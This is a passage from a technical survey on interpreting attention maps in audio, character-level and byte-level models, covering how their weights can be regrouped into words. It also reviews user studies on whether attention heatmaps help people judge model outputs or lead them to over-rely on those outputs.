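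The heads attended to certain positions even when the recording was silent, so Woo and colleagues subtracted the weights for a silent recording, much as Du and colleagues did with blank videos. The corrected maps located sounds more accurately than the models' own answers did. On one set of recordings, average overlap rose from 0.21 to 0.33 for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 0.09 to 0.31 for Audio Flamingo 3.

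The raw attention that scored 1.88 out of 100 also came from a Qwen2.5-Omni model. The two tests used different model sizes, recordings and questions, so their scores are not directly comparable. The results still make it unlikely that attention in these models lacks timing information. The information is in a few heads, and a plain map of the whole model can hide it.

Changes in attention can also show where a sound occurs, without a search for heads. In *Steering Where to Listen*, Lin and Lee (2026) altered a model's internal vectors to strengthen an instruction and recorded where attention changed most. In recordings with three sounds, this point located the sound they had asked about with 61% overlap in Qwen2-Audio and 69% in Audio Flamingo 3, compared with 28% for a random choice. The test was easier than finding sounds in ordinary recordings because they used the true length of each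 sound.

A map from the selected heads can still be a poor explanation of what the model wrote. In one set of home recordings, the map marked the sound correctly but the answer missed it almost completely for 31% of the questions that Audio Flamingo 3 answered with a time. The reverse happened in no more than 2% of cases. Switching off the heads usually made the models' answers worse, so the models use them, but someone who saw only the map would expect many correct answers that the model did not give.

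The heads also don't reliably show whether a sound is present, a decision Woo and colleagues left to the model. Sun, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *From Attention to Semantics*, examined 495 captions from Audio Flamingo 3 and found that the model attended to the audio about as much when it described invented sounds as when it described real ones. The total amount of attention is therefore a doubtful sign that a model is relying on the recording. *Listen First, Then Answer* (2026) had treated it as one after training on timestamps increased the attention that two models gave to audio.

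One caption mentioned flowing water, which was in the recording, and a bleating goat, which was not. The attention maps for the two sounds peaked at different moments. When Sun and colleagues silenced the ten positions with the most attention for the goat and asked for a new caption, it mentioned neither the goat nor the water. The map had marked audio that affected the caption, but a reader could not tell from the map that the goat was not in the recording.

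## Character-level text: where the weight falls when letters are the input

Most language models read text that a separate program, called a tokenizer, has already cut into word pieces. Character models read one letter, space or punctuation mark at a time. Byte models read bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text. An English letter takes one byte and a Russian letter takes two. Neither kind of model needs a fixed list of word pieces.

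Attention maps from character-level models are hard to read because a letter means very little by itself. For this reason, Gao, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) thought attention might suit letters less well than words, though the letter-by-letter translation models in their paper, *Character-Level Translation with Self-attention*, worked well. A map can show heavy weight on the *c* in *ocean*, but that letter alone is not a convincing reason for a translation.

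### One sentence in words and in letters

The phrase "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily" has six words and 35 characters, counting spaces. Its self-attention map has 6 × 6 = 36 cells if the inputs are words and 35 × 35 = 1,225 if they are characters. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used word pieces averaging 4.56 bytes each for comparison. At that average, a byte model's map of a text would have about 21 times as many cells as a word-piece model's map.

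Suppose a word model puts 0.60 of its weight on *ocean* and 0.08 on each of the other words. A character model might put 0.10 on each letter of *ocean*, 0.20 on the space after it, and spread the remaining 0.30 over the other 29 positions, which would make the space the brightest cell on its map.

The attention map looks the same whether the space's vector contains information about *ocean* or is nearly empty. If it contains that information, the two models put similar weight on the word, 0.60 in one and 0.70 in the other. If it is nearly empty, the space is an attention sink.

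### Spaces in Finnish

Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2020), in *Understanding Pure Character-Based Neural Machine Translation*, examined where attention falls in a recurrent network that translated Finnish into English letter by letter. It had one attention layer with one head, so there was only one map to study. The input had a separator between adjacent words or punctuation marks.

When the researchers added up the attention over a whole test set, each character's total roughly followed its frequency in Finnish. They concluded that the network treated most characters equally over the whole translation. But its attention could still have been selective. Even a network that found exactly the right word at every step would give common letters the highest totals, because they fill most of the positions in any word.

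The separator received far more attention per occurrence than other characters. It was the most attended position in 31.4% of output steps, a share that was 39.6% when the network was writing a separator and 29.6% when it was writing anything else.

In BERT, heads seem to attend to the separator when they have no useful information to add. Tang and colleagues reject that explanation for their network. One BERT head can add nothing while others process the input, but their network had only one head that could attend to the Finnish sentence. They also found that the separators contained information about the words before them.

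The evidence for this came from probes, small classifiers trained to recover a fact from the network's internal vectors. One probe classified whether an English word was the correct translation of an ambiguous Finnish word, and the others identified grammatical features. Tang and colleagues gave the probes the vector of a word's first or last character, the average over all its characters, or the output of an untrained recurrent network that processed the vectors in order. The table gives the best accuracy from three encoder layers.

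| What the probe had to find | First character | Last character | Average | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | 83.0% | 80.9% | 81.6% | 83.9% |
| Part of speech | 92.1% | 87.4% | 94.8% | 92.8% |
| Number | 73.1% | 72.1% | 75.3% | 95.5% |
| Grammatical case | 55.8% | 57.9% | 60.4% | 92.3% |
| Locative case | 24.0% | 24.5% | 27.3% | 81.6% |

In the grammar rows, the last character is the separator. The untrained network had learned nothing about Finnish, but it preserved the order of the characters, which made a great difference for number and case. The information was therefore spread over the whole word, so a map that highlights one letter cannot show where the network found a noun's case.

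Including the separator made the grammar probes more accurate and the word-meaning probe less accurate. Finnish expresses much of its grammar in the middle and at the end of words, so the separator, which comes just after the ending, is a natural place for that information to collect.

Tang and colleagues then trained a new network that could attend only to separators. The restriction lowered the translation score by 1.2 points, from 17.2 to 16.0 BLEU. A word-piece network that could attend only to the last piece of each word lost 2.6 points. Separators can therefore hold most of the information needed for translation, but the restriction forced the new network to store information there, and the original network may have stored less in them.

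A single head can also be idle at some steps, because a network that has written *Helsin* can add *ki* with little information from the source. *Are Character-level Translations Worth the Wait?* (2023) used gradients to measure the source's influence in ByT5, a byte-level transformer. That influence was strongest at the start of each output word, then fell quickly as the letters already written in that word gained influence. For Russian output, the source's influence also rose at every second byte, where a new letter began.

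So some of the weight on Finnish separators may have had little effect, particularly in the middle of English words. The probes are good evidence that separators carry information, but they don't show whether the decoder used it. Comparing the lengths of the weighted vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for BERT, would be a more direct test.

### Comparing one model's letter maps with another's

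Gao and colleagues asked whether a character model still learns good alignments when it translates from several languages. They trained transformers to translate United Nations documents into English from French, Spanish, Chinese or a mixture of these, after converting the Chinese characters into Latin letters. They expected a model with only one source language to learn the best alignments, and used its maps as the standard for the multilingual models.

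They took the last layer's cross-attention for 500 sentences per language and used canonical correlation analysis to compare the maps. This method finds weighted combinations of the entries in two sets of data that rise and fall together. The correlation was strong when the model was trained on French and Spanish together. It was weaker for both languages when the training included Chinese, and weakest for Chinese itself.

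The measure tests whether two models have related attention patterns, but not whether either pattern is correct, since the comparison included no human alignments and both models could make the same mistakes. Maps can also correlate highly without looking alike, because the method can match different combinations of entries. The last layer was also a doubtful choice, because Garg and colleagues found better word alignments one layer earlier.

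Translation quality did not match the clarity of the maps either. Adding Chinese to the training made the standard transformer's French maps noisier: weight concentrated on a few characters, and many word alignments disappeared. Yet its French translations improved slightly, from 32.5 to 32.9 BLEU, perhaps because it had trained on twice as many sentence pairs. Its Chinese translations got worse, from 38.7 to 37.9.

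Gao and colleagues also tested a version that blends each character with its neighbours, in windows of three, five and seven characters, before self-attention. Its maps deteriorated less when the team added Chinese. A bright cell in such a map represents a short stretch of text around the letter printed beside it, which is probably closer to what a reader wants to know.

### When letters are the right unit

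Attention maps over letters are easy to read when each output letter depends on only one or two input letters. *Exact Hard Monotonic Attention for Character-Level Transduction* (2019) points out that the output follows the order of the input almost entirely when turning spelling into pronunciation, writing names in another alphabet and inflecting words.

*Morphological Inflection Generation with Hard Monotonic Attention* (2016) found that ordinary attention learned nearly perfect in-order alignments for German verb forms. But an in-order alignment could still be linguistically wrong. When *flog* became *fliege*, the network matched *o* with *i* and *g* with *eg*, while a linguist would match *o* with *ie* and *g* with *g*.

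Characters also sharpened Whisper's maps in tests by Yeh and colleagues, but in those tests the characters were the output and the input was audio. Splitting a word into letters gave the map more rows without spreading each row's weight over more input positions. Making the input finer has the opposite effect, because it spreads each row's weight over more positions, each of which is less meaningful.

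### How a byte model copies text

The October 2026 study by Wang and colleagues tested whether a byte model forms larger units by itself. The model has about a billion parameters and 28 layers, a quarter of which use softmax attention. The researchers gave it a phrase, an instruction to copy the phrase, and the copy, and recorded where each position in the copy attended. They used ten phrases, each made of six five-letter words, such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily", with the spaces removed.

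In the middle layers, the map looked more like a staircase than a diagonal line. Several output letters in a row attended to the same position near the end of a chunk, then the next few attended to a position near the end of the next chunk. The model had apparently gathered information about the preceding letters at those positions. If it had copied one letter at a time, as an induction head would, the map should have shown a diagonal, with attention moving one letter along the original at each step.

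The pattern also appeared when spaces, vertical bars, semicolons or the word *and* separated the words, so it does not depend on the space character. The strongest evidence for this is the text with no separators. However, the experiment only tested five-letter words, and the maps averaged all the heads in a layer. Each row was also rescaled to show only the attention on the original phrase, so the maps do not show how much attention went elsewhere.

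Wang and colleagues write that attention patterns alone cannot establish whether the gathered information is enough for the model to work with. They therefore made some layers work on chunks and left the model's parameters unchanged. A smaller byte model read the prompt and started a new chunk wherever the next byte was hard to predict, aiming for one chunk per four bytes. If $h_i$ is the vector at byte $i$ and $P_j$ is a chunk, then

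$$z_j=\frac{1}{|P_j|}\sum_{i\in P_j}h_i,\qquad \hat h_i=h_i+\Delta_{j(i)}$$

The chosen layers received only the averages $z_j$. Each byte's new vector was then its old vector plus $\Delta_{j(i)}$, the change those layers had made to the most recently completed chunk.

When the letter vectors were pooled in layers 21 to 27 of the model's 28 layers, performance stayed close to that of the unaltered model on tests of knowledge, spelling and questions about images. Pooling in earlier layers reduced performance much more. The later layers therefore mostly don't need a separate vector for each letter of the prompt.

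The result does not confirm every detail of the attention maps. Pooling averaged all the bytes in a chunk, while the maps highlighted particular positions near the end. The chunk boundaries came from another model's predictions. The bytes also kept their old vectors alongside the pooled changes, and each newly written byte remained its own chunk.

The same treatment badly damaged a word-piece model in nearly every set of layers. Wang and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that byte models in particular tolerate pooling. But they combined about four tokens at a time in both models. Four tokens cover about four letters in the byte model and roughly 18 in the word-piece model, so the word-piece test removed much more detail.

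A map from this byte model can show which chunk the model read, but not which letter mattered. Suppose the model is copying *waves* and all five output letters attend to the *s* of the original. The *s* is bright because information about the whole word has collected there. If we changed the *v* to a *g*, the model should write *wages*, although the map might look the same. To find out which letters affect the output, we have to change them and see whether the output changes.

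The model handles individual letters almost perfectly, even though its attention maps can fail to show them. After further training that included spelling exercises, it scored 99.6% on a test of spelling and editing words, compared with 76.4% for a word-piece model of similar size.

### Adding the weights back up

The obvious repair is to combine the letters' weights into one weight per word. *Inseq* (2023), which describes software for explaining text generators, calls this kind of merging a fundamental but often overlooked step. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) gives a rule for words that BERT's tokenizer had split, about 8% of its data. It adds up the weights that go to a word's pieces and averages the weights that come from them:

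$$w(a\to b)=\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i\in a}\sum_{j\in b}\alpha_{ij}$$

Here $a$ is the word that attends, $b$ is the word it attends to, and $|a|$ is the number of pieces in $a$. The weights in each row still sum to 1. In the earlier example, the letters of *ocean* would together get 5 × 0.10 = 0.50.

Summing the weights on a word's letters favours long words. If each letter of *international* gets 0.02 and the word *a* gets 0.06, the sums are 0.26 and 0.06. Some researchers average the incoming weights instead, which gives 0.02 and 0.06 and reverses the order. The sum has the clearer meaning because it is the proportion of the blend that came from the word's positions. To allow for length, a reader can compare the sum with the word's share of the characters in the text.

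Wang, Cui and Zhang (2020), in *Does Chinese BERT Encode Word Structure?*, used averages to study attention from characters to words, but they also examined attention between individual characters. In one head, the first character of a word put 64.7% of its weight on the last character of the same word, a pattern that regrouping the characters into words would have hidden. No head in that layer put more than 31.5% on the next character in general, so this head was not just attending to whatever came next. The model had learned where many words end, although Chinese text has no spaces to mark them.

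Spaces make regrouping difficult in other languages. The space in the example has a weight of 0.20. Counting it as part of *ocean* brings that word's total to 0.70, counting it as part of *waves* adds 0.20 to that word instead, and dropping it loses a fifth of the weight. The Finnish probes support assigning a separator to the word before it, but they examined only one recurrent network, and another model may gather information at a different position.

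Averaging the rows of an output word has a similar problem. The first letter of a translated word may depend heavily on the source and the later letters hardly at all, so the average can hide the step that determined the word.

Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl (2025), in *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer*, use a method that avoids some of these losses. They divide the text into segments, usually words, and represent each segment by a sum of weighted value vectors:

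$$s_{i,k}=\sum_{j\in\text{segment }k}\alpha_{ij}v_j$$

The attending position $i$ is set to the last token of a segment, because a language model uses that position to predict the start of the next segment. The segment vectors add up exactly to the head's output.

Keeping the vectors matters when letters partly cancel each other out. Suppose two letters each have a weight of 0.3, with value vectors (2, 1) and (−2, 1). Their weights add up to 0.6, but their weighted vectors add up to (0, 0.6) because the first entries cancel. Adding the lengths of the two weighted vectors instead would give 1.34, more than twice the length of their sum.

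Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl developed the method to give an existing model a new tokenizer. They train the new tokens until the segment vectors match those of the original model, but they do not test the vectors as explanations. Plotting the vectors' lengths would give a word-level map that is more informative than attention weights alone. But by the later layers, a segment's vector also contains information from other words, which no grouping of positions can remove.

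Regrouped weights therefore still need testing, preferably on whole words. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that scores for spoken words were much more reliable when researchers altered whole words than when they added up scores for smaller slices. For written text, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* groups each head's weights by passage, then compares them with the effect of removing passages.

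### Models that form their own chunks

Other models have grouping built in. In the Byte Latent Transformer, which Wang and colleagues contrast with their own model, the first layers combine bytes into chunks of varying length, the middle layers work on the chunks, and the last layers turn them back into bytes. An attention map from the middle layers is smaller because its units are chunks instead of bytes, but it doesn't show what happened inside each chunk. The chunks also may not be words, since they start at bytes that are hard to predict.

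The boundaries may also reveal little about what a model knows. In *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries*, Haltiuk (2026) hypothesizes that a byte model's boundaries can be moved almost independently of its abilities, and offers preliminary measurements and a plan for testing this. If this is right, two equally capable models could produce quite different maps of the same sentence only because they divide it in different places.

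*Area Attention* (Li, Kaiser and colleagues, 2019) lets the model attend to groups of neighbouring positions at every step. A group's key is the average of its members' keys, and its value is the sum of their values. In letter-by-letter English-to-German translation, this raised the largest transformer's score from 26.0 to 26.6 BLEU. In the paper's examples, heads attended to the whole word that a letter belonged to and to other relevant words.

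Such a map can give a whole word its own weight, but it has many entries. With groups of up to five characters, the 35-character phrase has 35 + 34 + 33 + 32 + 31 = 165 groups, many of which overlap. *Ocean*, *ocea* and *cean* each have a separate weight, so the weight on *ocean* alone can understate how much the head uses that word. The weight on a group also applies in full to every letter in it. A weight of 0.5 on *ocean* adds half of each letter's value vector, whereas ordinary attention would divide that 0.5 among the five letters.

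## Studies with people: whether the maps help readers

Researchers have tested attention maps with people in two ways. Some compare a map with the words that people mark or look at. Others give readers the map and measure whether it helps them judge texts, predict the model's output or notice its mistakes. A map can match the words people mark or look at without helping them, for instance if it highlights only words they would have noticed anyway.

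### Agreement with human highlights

In 2020, Sen and colleagues asked people to highlight the words that mattered for classifying reviews. Bibal and colleagues report that agreement between people on this task was around 70%, so no map could have matched everyone. Attention in recurrent networks matched the highlights fairly well, especially on words the annotators agreed on.

Eye-tracking records where people look as they read, without asking them to choose words. *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sood, Tannert and colleagues, 2020) compared the gaze of 23 readers with the attention of neural networks. Gaze and attention were more alike on easier tasks. Recurrent and convolutional networks did worse when their attention differed more from people's, but this pattern did not hold for the transformer XLNet. For sentiment tasks, *Does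 Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) found that people and networks both favour adjectives, but people also look at nouns and adverbs.

Other researchers show people the map first and ask whether it makes sense. Vashishth and colleagues had judges assess the three words with the most attention in 200 examples. The judges agreed closely with one another (Cohen's κ above 0.8, where 1 is perfect), but that doesn't show that they approved of the words. People may also accept a highlighted word that they would not have marked themselves.

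DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, made it possible to compare maps' agreement with people and their faithfulness to the model. They assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, then scored several kinds of map from the same model. The agreement score is higher when a map ranks the marked words above the rest, up to a maximum of 1. To measure faithfulness, they removed between 1% and 50% of the words, starting with the highest-ranked, and averaged the fall in the model's confidence. The table gives both scores for five of the datasets.

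| Dataset | Agreement: attention | Agreement: LIME | Agreement: random | Fall: attention | Fall: LIME | Fall: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Fact-checking | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.244 | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Reading questions | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
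| Sentence pairs | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Attention matched human highlights better than LIME did on three of the five datasets, but removing LIME's top words always had a larger effect than removing attention's. On the fact-checking and reading questions, removing the words with the most attention had barely more effect than removing random ones. A map that matches human highlights is therefore plausible, but the model may still have relied on other words.

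A mismatch is also hard to interpret because annotators often mark only enough evidence to justify an answer, so a model can use good evidence that nobody marked. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected fuller annotations for some datasets.

On the two datasets with the longest texts, attention scored 0.506 and 0.525 for agreement, while a random order scored 0.014 and 0.074. Yet removing the words with the most attention changed almost nothing. The high scores may be an artefact, because a map that gives every word the same weight would score about 0.51 and 0.54 under one common way of computing this measure.

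### Judging reviews with highlighted words

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) tested whether people could tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by people who had only imagined a stay. Each condition had 80 people, who each judged 20 reviews. The heatmap marked the ten most heavily weighted words in shades of blue. The weights came from a linear classifier, a simple model with one fixed weight per word, not from attention. Like an attention map, the heatmap did not show which answer a word supported.

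| What people saw with the review | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's answer | 61.9% |
| The model's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The model's answer and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| The model's answer and a statement that it is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The model alone was right 87% of the time. A heatmap without the model's answer helped participants only slightly, and Lai and Tan suspect that even this gain depended on the three training examples. One participant noticed that the fake example used "my" and "I" often, and looked for the same pattern elsewhere.

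Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, gave another 480 people a short tutorial before asking them to tell fake reviews from genuine ones. Without further help, they got about 60% right. Blue highlights did not significantly improve accuracy. Accuracy rose to about 70% when words that suggested a fake review were highlighted in red and those that suggested a genuine one in green. Adding the model's answer did not significantly raise it further.

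The colours may have helped mainly by giving the answer away. A linear classifier decides by adding up positive and negative weights, so a reader who sees mostly dark red can guess "fake" without understanding why *Chicago* is red. (People who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places.)

Lai and colleagues also tested real attention maps. They averaged the attention from BERT's first token over the 12 heads of the last layer and highlighted the top ten words. LIME highlights for the same model helped people more, but they used red and green to show the sign of each word's weight. The attention highlights had only one colour, which may explain much of the difference. People did better with tutorials and explanations from a linear classifier than with those from BERT, even though BERT was more accurate (90.9% against 86.3%).

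### Predicting what a model will do

In the hotel experiments, a reader could do well by copying the model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed that option in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by asking 200 people to predict a simulated AI's answers from heatmaps. Each item was a wavy line with an added peak or valley, and the AI's answer depended on which had been added. The line had many similar bumps, so people needed the heatmap to find the added one. They practised on 20 lines with feedback, then took a test on 20 without it.

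A fully correct heatmap covered the peak or valley exactly. For other groups, Baer and colleagues shifted the heatmap sideways so that only part of it overlapped the peak or valley.

| Overlap | People | Correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. With 70% overlap, no participant got more than three quarters right, and reducing the overlap to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% overlap was inconclusive. Even with perfect heatmaps, many people scored near chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern.

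The heatmaps were artificial, and overlap is not on the same scale as a deletion test, so the results don't show how faithful an attention map has to be to help readers. They do suggest that a modest gain in faithfulness may make no difference to readers, and that even with a faithful map, readers can fail to learn how the model decides.

### Medical readers

Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, tested attention maps with five medical experts, who each sorted 200 research articles by type, such as randomised trial or systematic review. The experts saw an XLNet model's answer, the probability of that answer, and a map of the model's last-layer attention, averaged over the heads. After each article, they rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the probability and the highlighted words had been.

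The probability's average rating was above 4 for every type of article. The highlights' average ratings were much lower, at around 3 at most and often close to 2.

The model's F1 score was 0.97, so a map could add little to its answer. The map might have been more useful with a weaker model, or if the experts had been asked to find the model's errors. The study also measured how helpful the maps seemed, but did not report whether they made the experts more accurate. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, people's ratings of an explanation tracked their success at prediction only when the heatmap was fully correct. With less faithful maps, ratings may overstate or understate how much the maps help.

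### How the drawing changes the reading

People can misread a heatmap even when its scores are correct. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 short review sentences each, with the words coloured at random, and asked them to rate how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7.

Colour had by far the strongest effect, as it should. But participants also rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, perhaps because these had a larger coloured area. They gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words and lower ratings to words in long sentences. The word-length effect appeared again with 25 German speakers and with 60 people who saw scores from integrated gradients. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced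 the word-length effect with Wikipedia sentences and found that adjacent words also influence a word's rating.

Readers' own opinions about which words matter also interfered with their ratings. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3, unsure why it would be important. Readers may likewise ignore the heavy weight that attention maps often put on punctuation, even when the model has gathered information there.

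Bar charts removed the effect of word length in Schuff and colleagues' study, but the medical experts liked bars least. For systematic reviews, they rated background-colour highlights 2.58 and bars under the words 1.75. On a standard workload questionnaire, frustration averaged 49.4 with bars, 30.3 with background colour and 27.8 with no highlights. These differences are uncertain because there were only five experts and their scores varied widely, but they suggest that readers may not prefer the display they would read most accurately.

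### Confidence in wrong answers

A convincing map may persuade people to accept an answer they should have rejected. Lai and Tan found that people went along with the model 78.7% of the time with the heatmap and 73.4% of the time when the highlights fell on random words. Both rates were significantly higher than when people saw only the model's answer.

The real heatmap also made people more accurate, but mostly because they followed a good model more often. The model was right 87% of the time. If people had followed its answer 78.7% of the time, whether it was right or wrong, they would have scored 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71.2%, close to the actual 72.5%. If they had followed a model that was right only 40% of the time equally often, they would have scored 44%, which is worse than guessing.

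Some evidence suggests that people are not so easily misled. In all five conditions that Lai and Tan compared, people followed correct answers more often than wrong ones. However, the difference was significant only in the condition with the accuracy statement and the one with random highlights, so little of it can be credited to the real heatmap.

Research on AI explanations in general is also divided. Baer and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right, and others in which explanations reduced overreliance and improved decisions. They also describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which incorrect explanations made people worse at identifying birds, especially non-experts. Readers who need the model's help often lack the knowledge that lets an expert notice when an explanation makes no sense.

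Most of this evidence comes from explanations other than attention maps. The risk could be greater with attention, because vision-language models often attend to the right region while giving the wrong answer, so a map may reassure readers just when they should be checking the answer. A developer can also train a model so that its map leaves out words the model relies on, such as gendered pronouns. Bibal and colleagues report that this led users to believe biased models were fair.

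Telling readers how accurate the model is does not always solve this. In another experiment by Lai and Tan, people followed the model more often when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy. Adding that it was "correct 5 out of 10 times" lowered how often they followed it by about ten percentage points.

### What a test with video or sound would need

The experiments above used text or simple curves, which a reader can take in at a glance. A video map changes as the scene moves, and a sound map requires the listener to match a picture to a sound. Kibria and colleagues found that evaluations of explanations for multimodal models generally gave little consideration to these differences in how people take in information.

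The video tool *IKIWISI* (2025) draws a grid over a video's key frames, with green where a model reports an object and red where it does not. In a pilot study, people struggled to match cells across two grids side by side, and the designers reduced the display to one. The colours show the model's answers instead of its attention, but comparing an attention map with the original video requires similar matching, so readers may find that difficult too.

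To test whether attention maps help people judge a model's answers about video or sound, researchers could show people clips with the model's answers, a known share of them wrong, and ask which answers to accept. One group would see only the clip and the answer, a second would also see the attention map, and a third would see a map from a different clip, to measure how much seeing any map raises confidence. A fourth group would get a time range picked by a person, such as "look at 0:35 to 0:38". If the attention map helped no more than the time range, its value would lie in pointing people to the right moment, whether or not the model had used that moment.

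Researchers would also have to record how long people took, since a map that requires three viewings may be no better than watching the clip again. For sound, they could compare a highlighted spectrogram with playback of only the highlighted passage.
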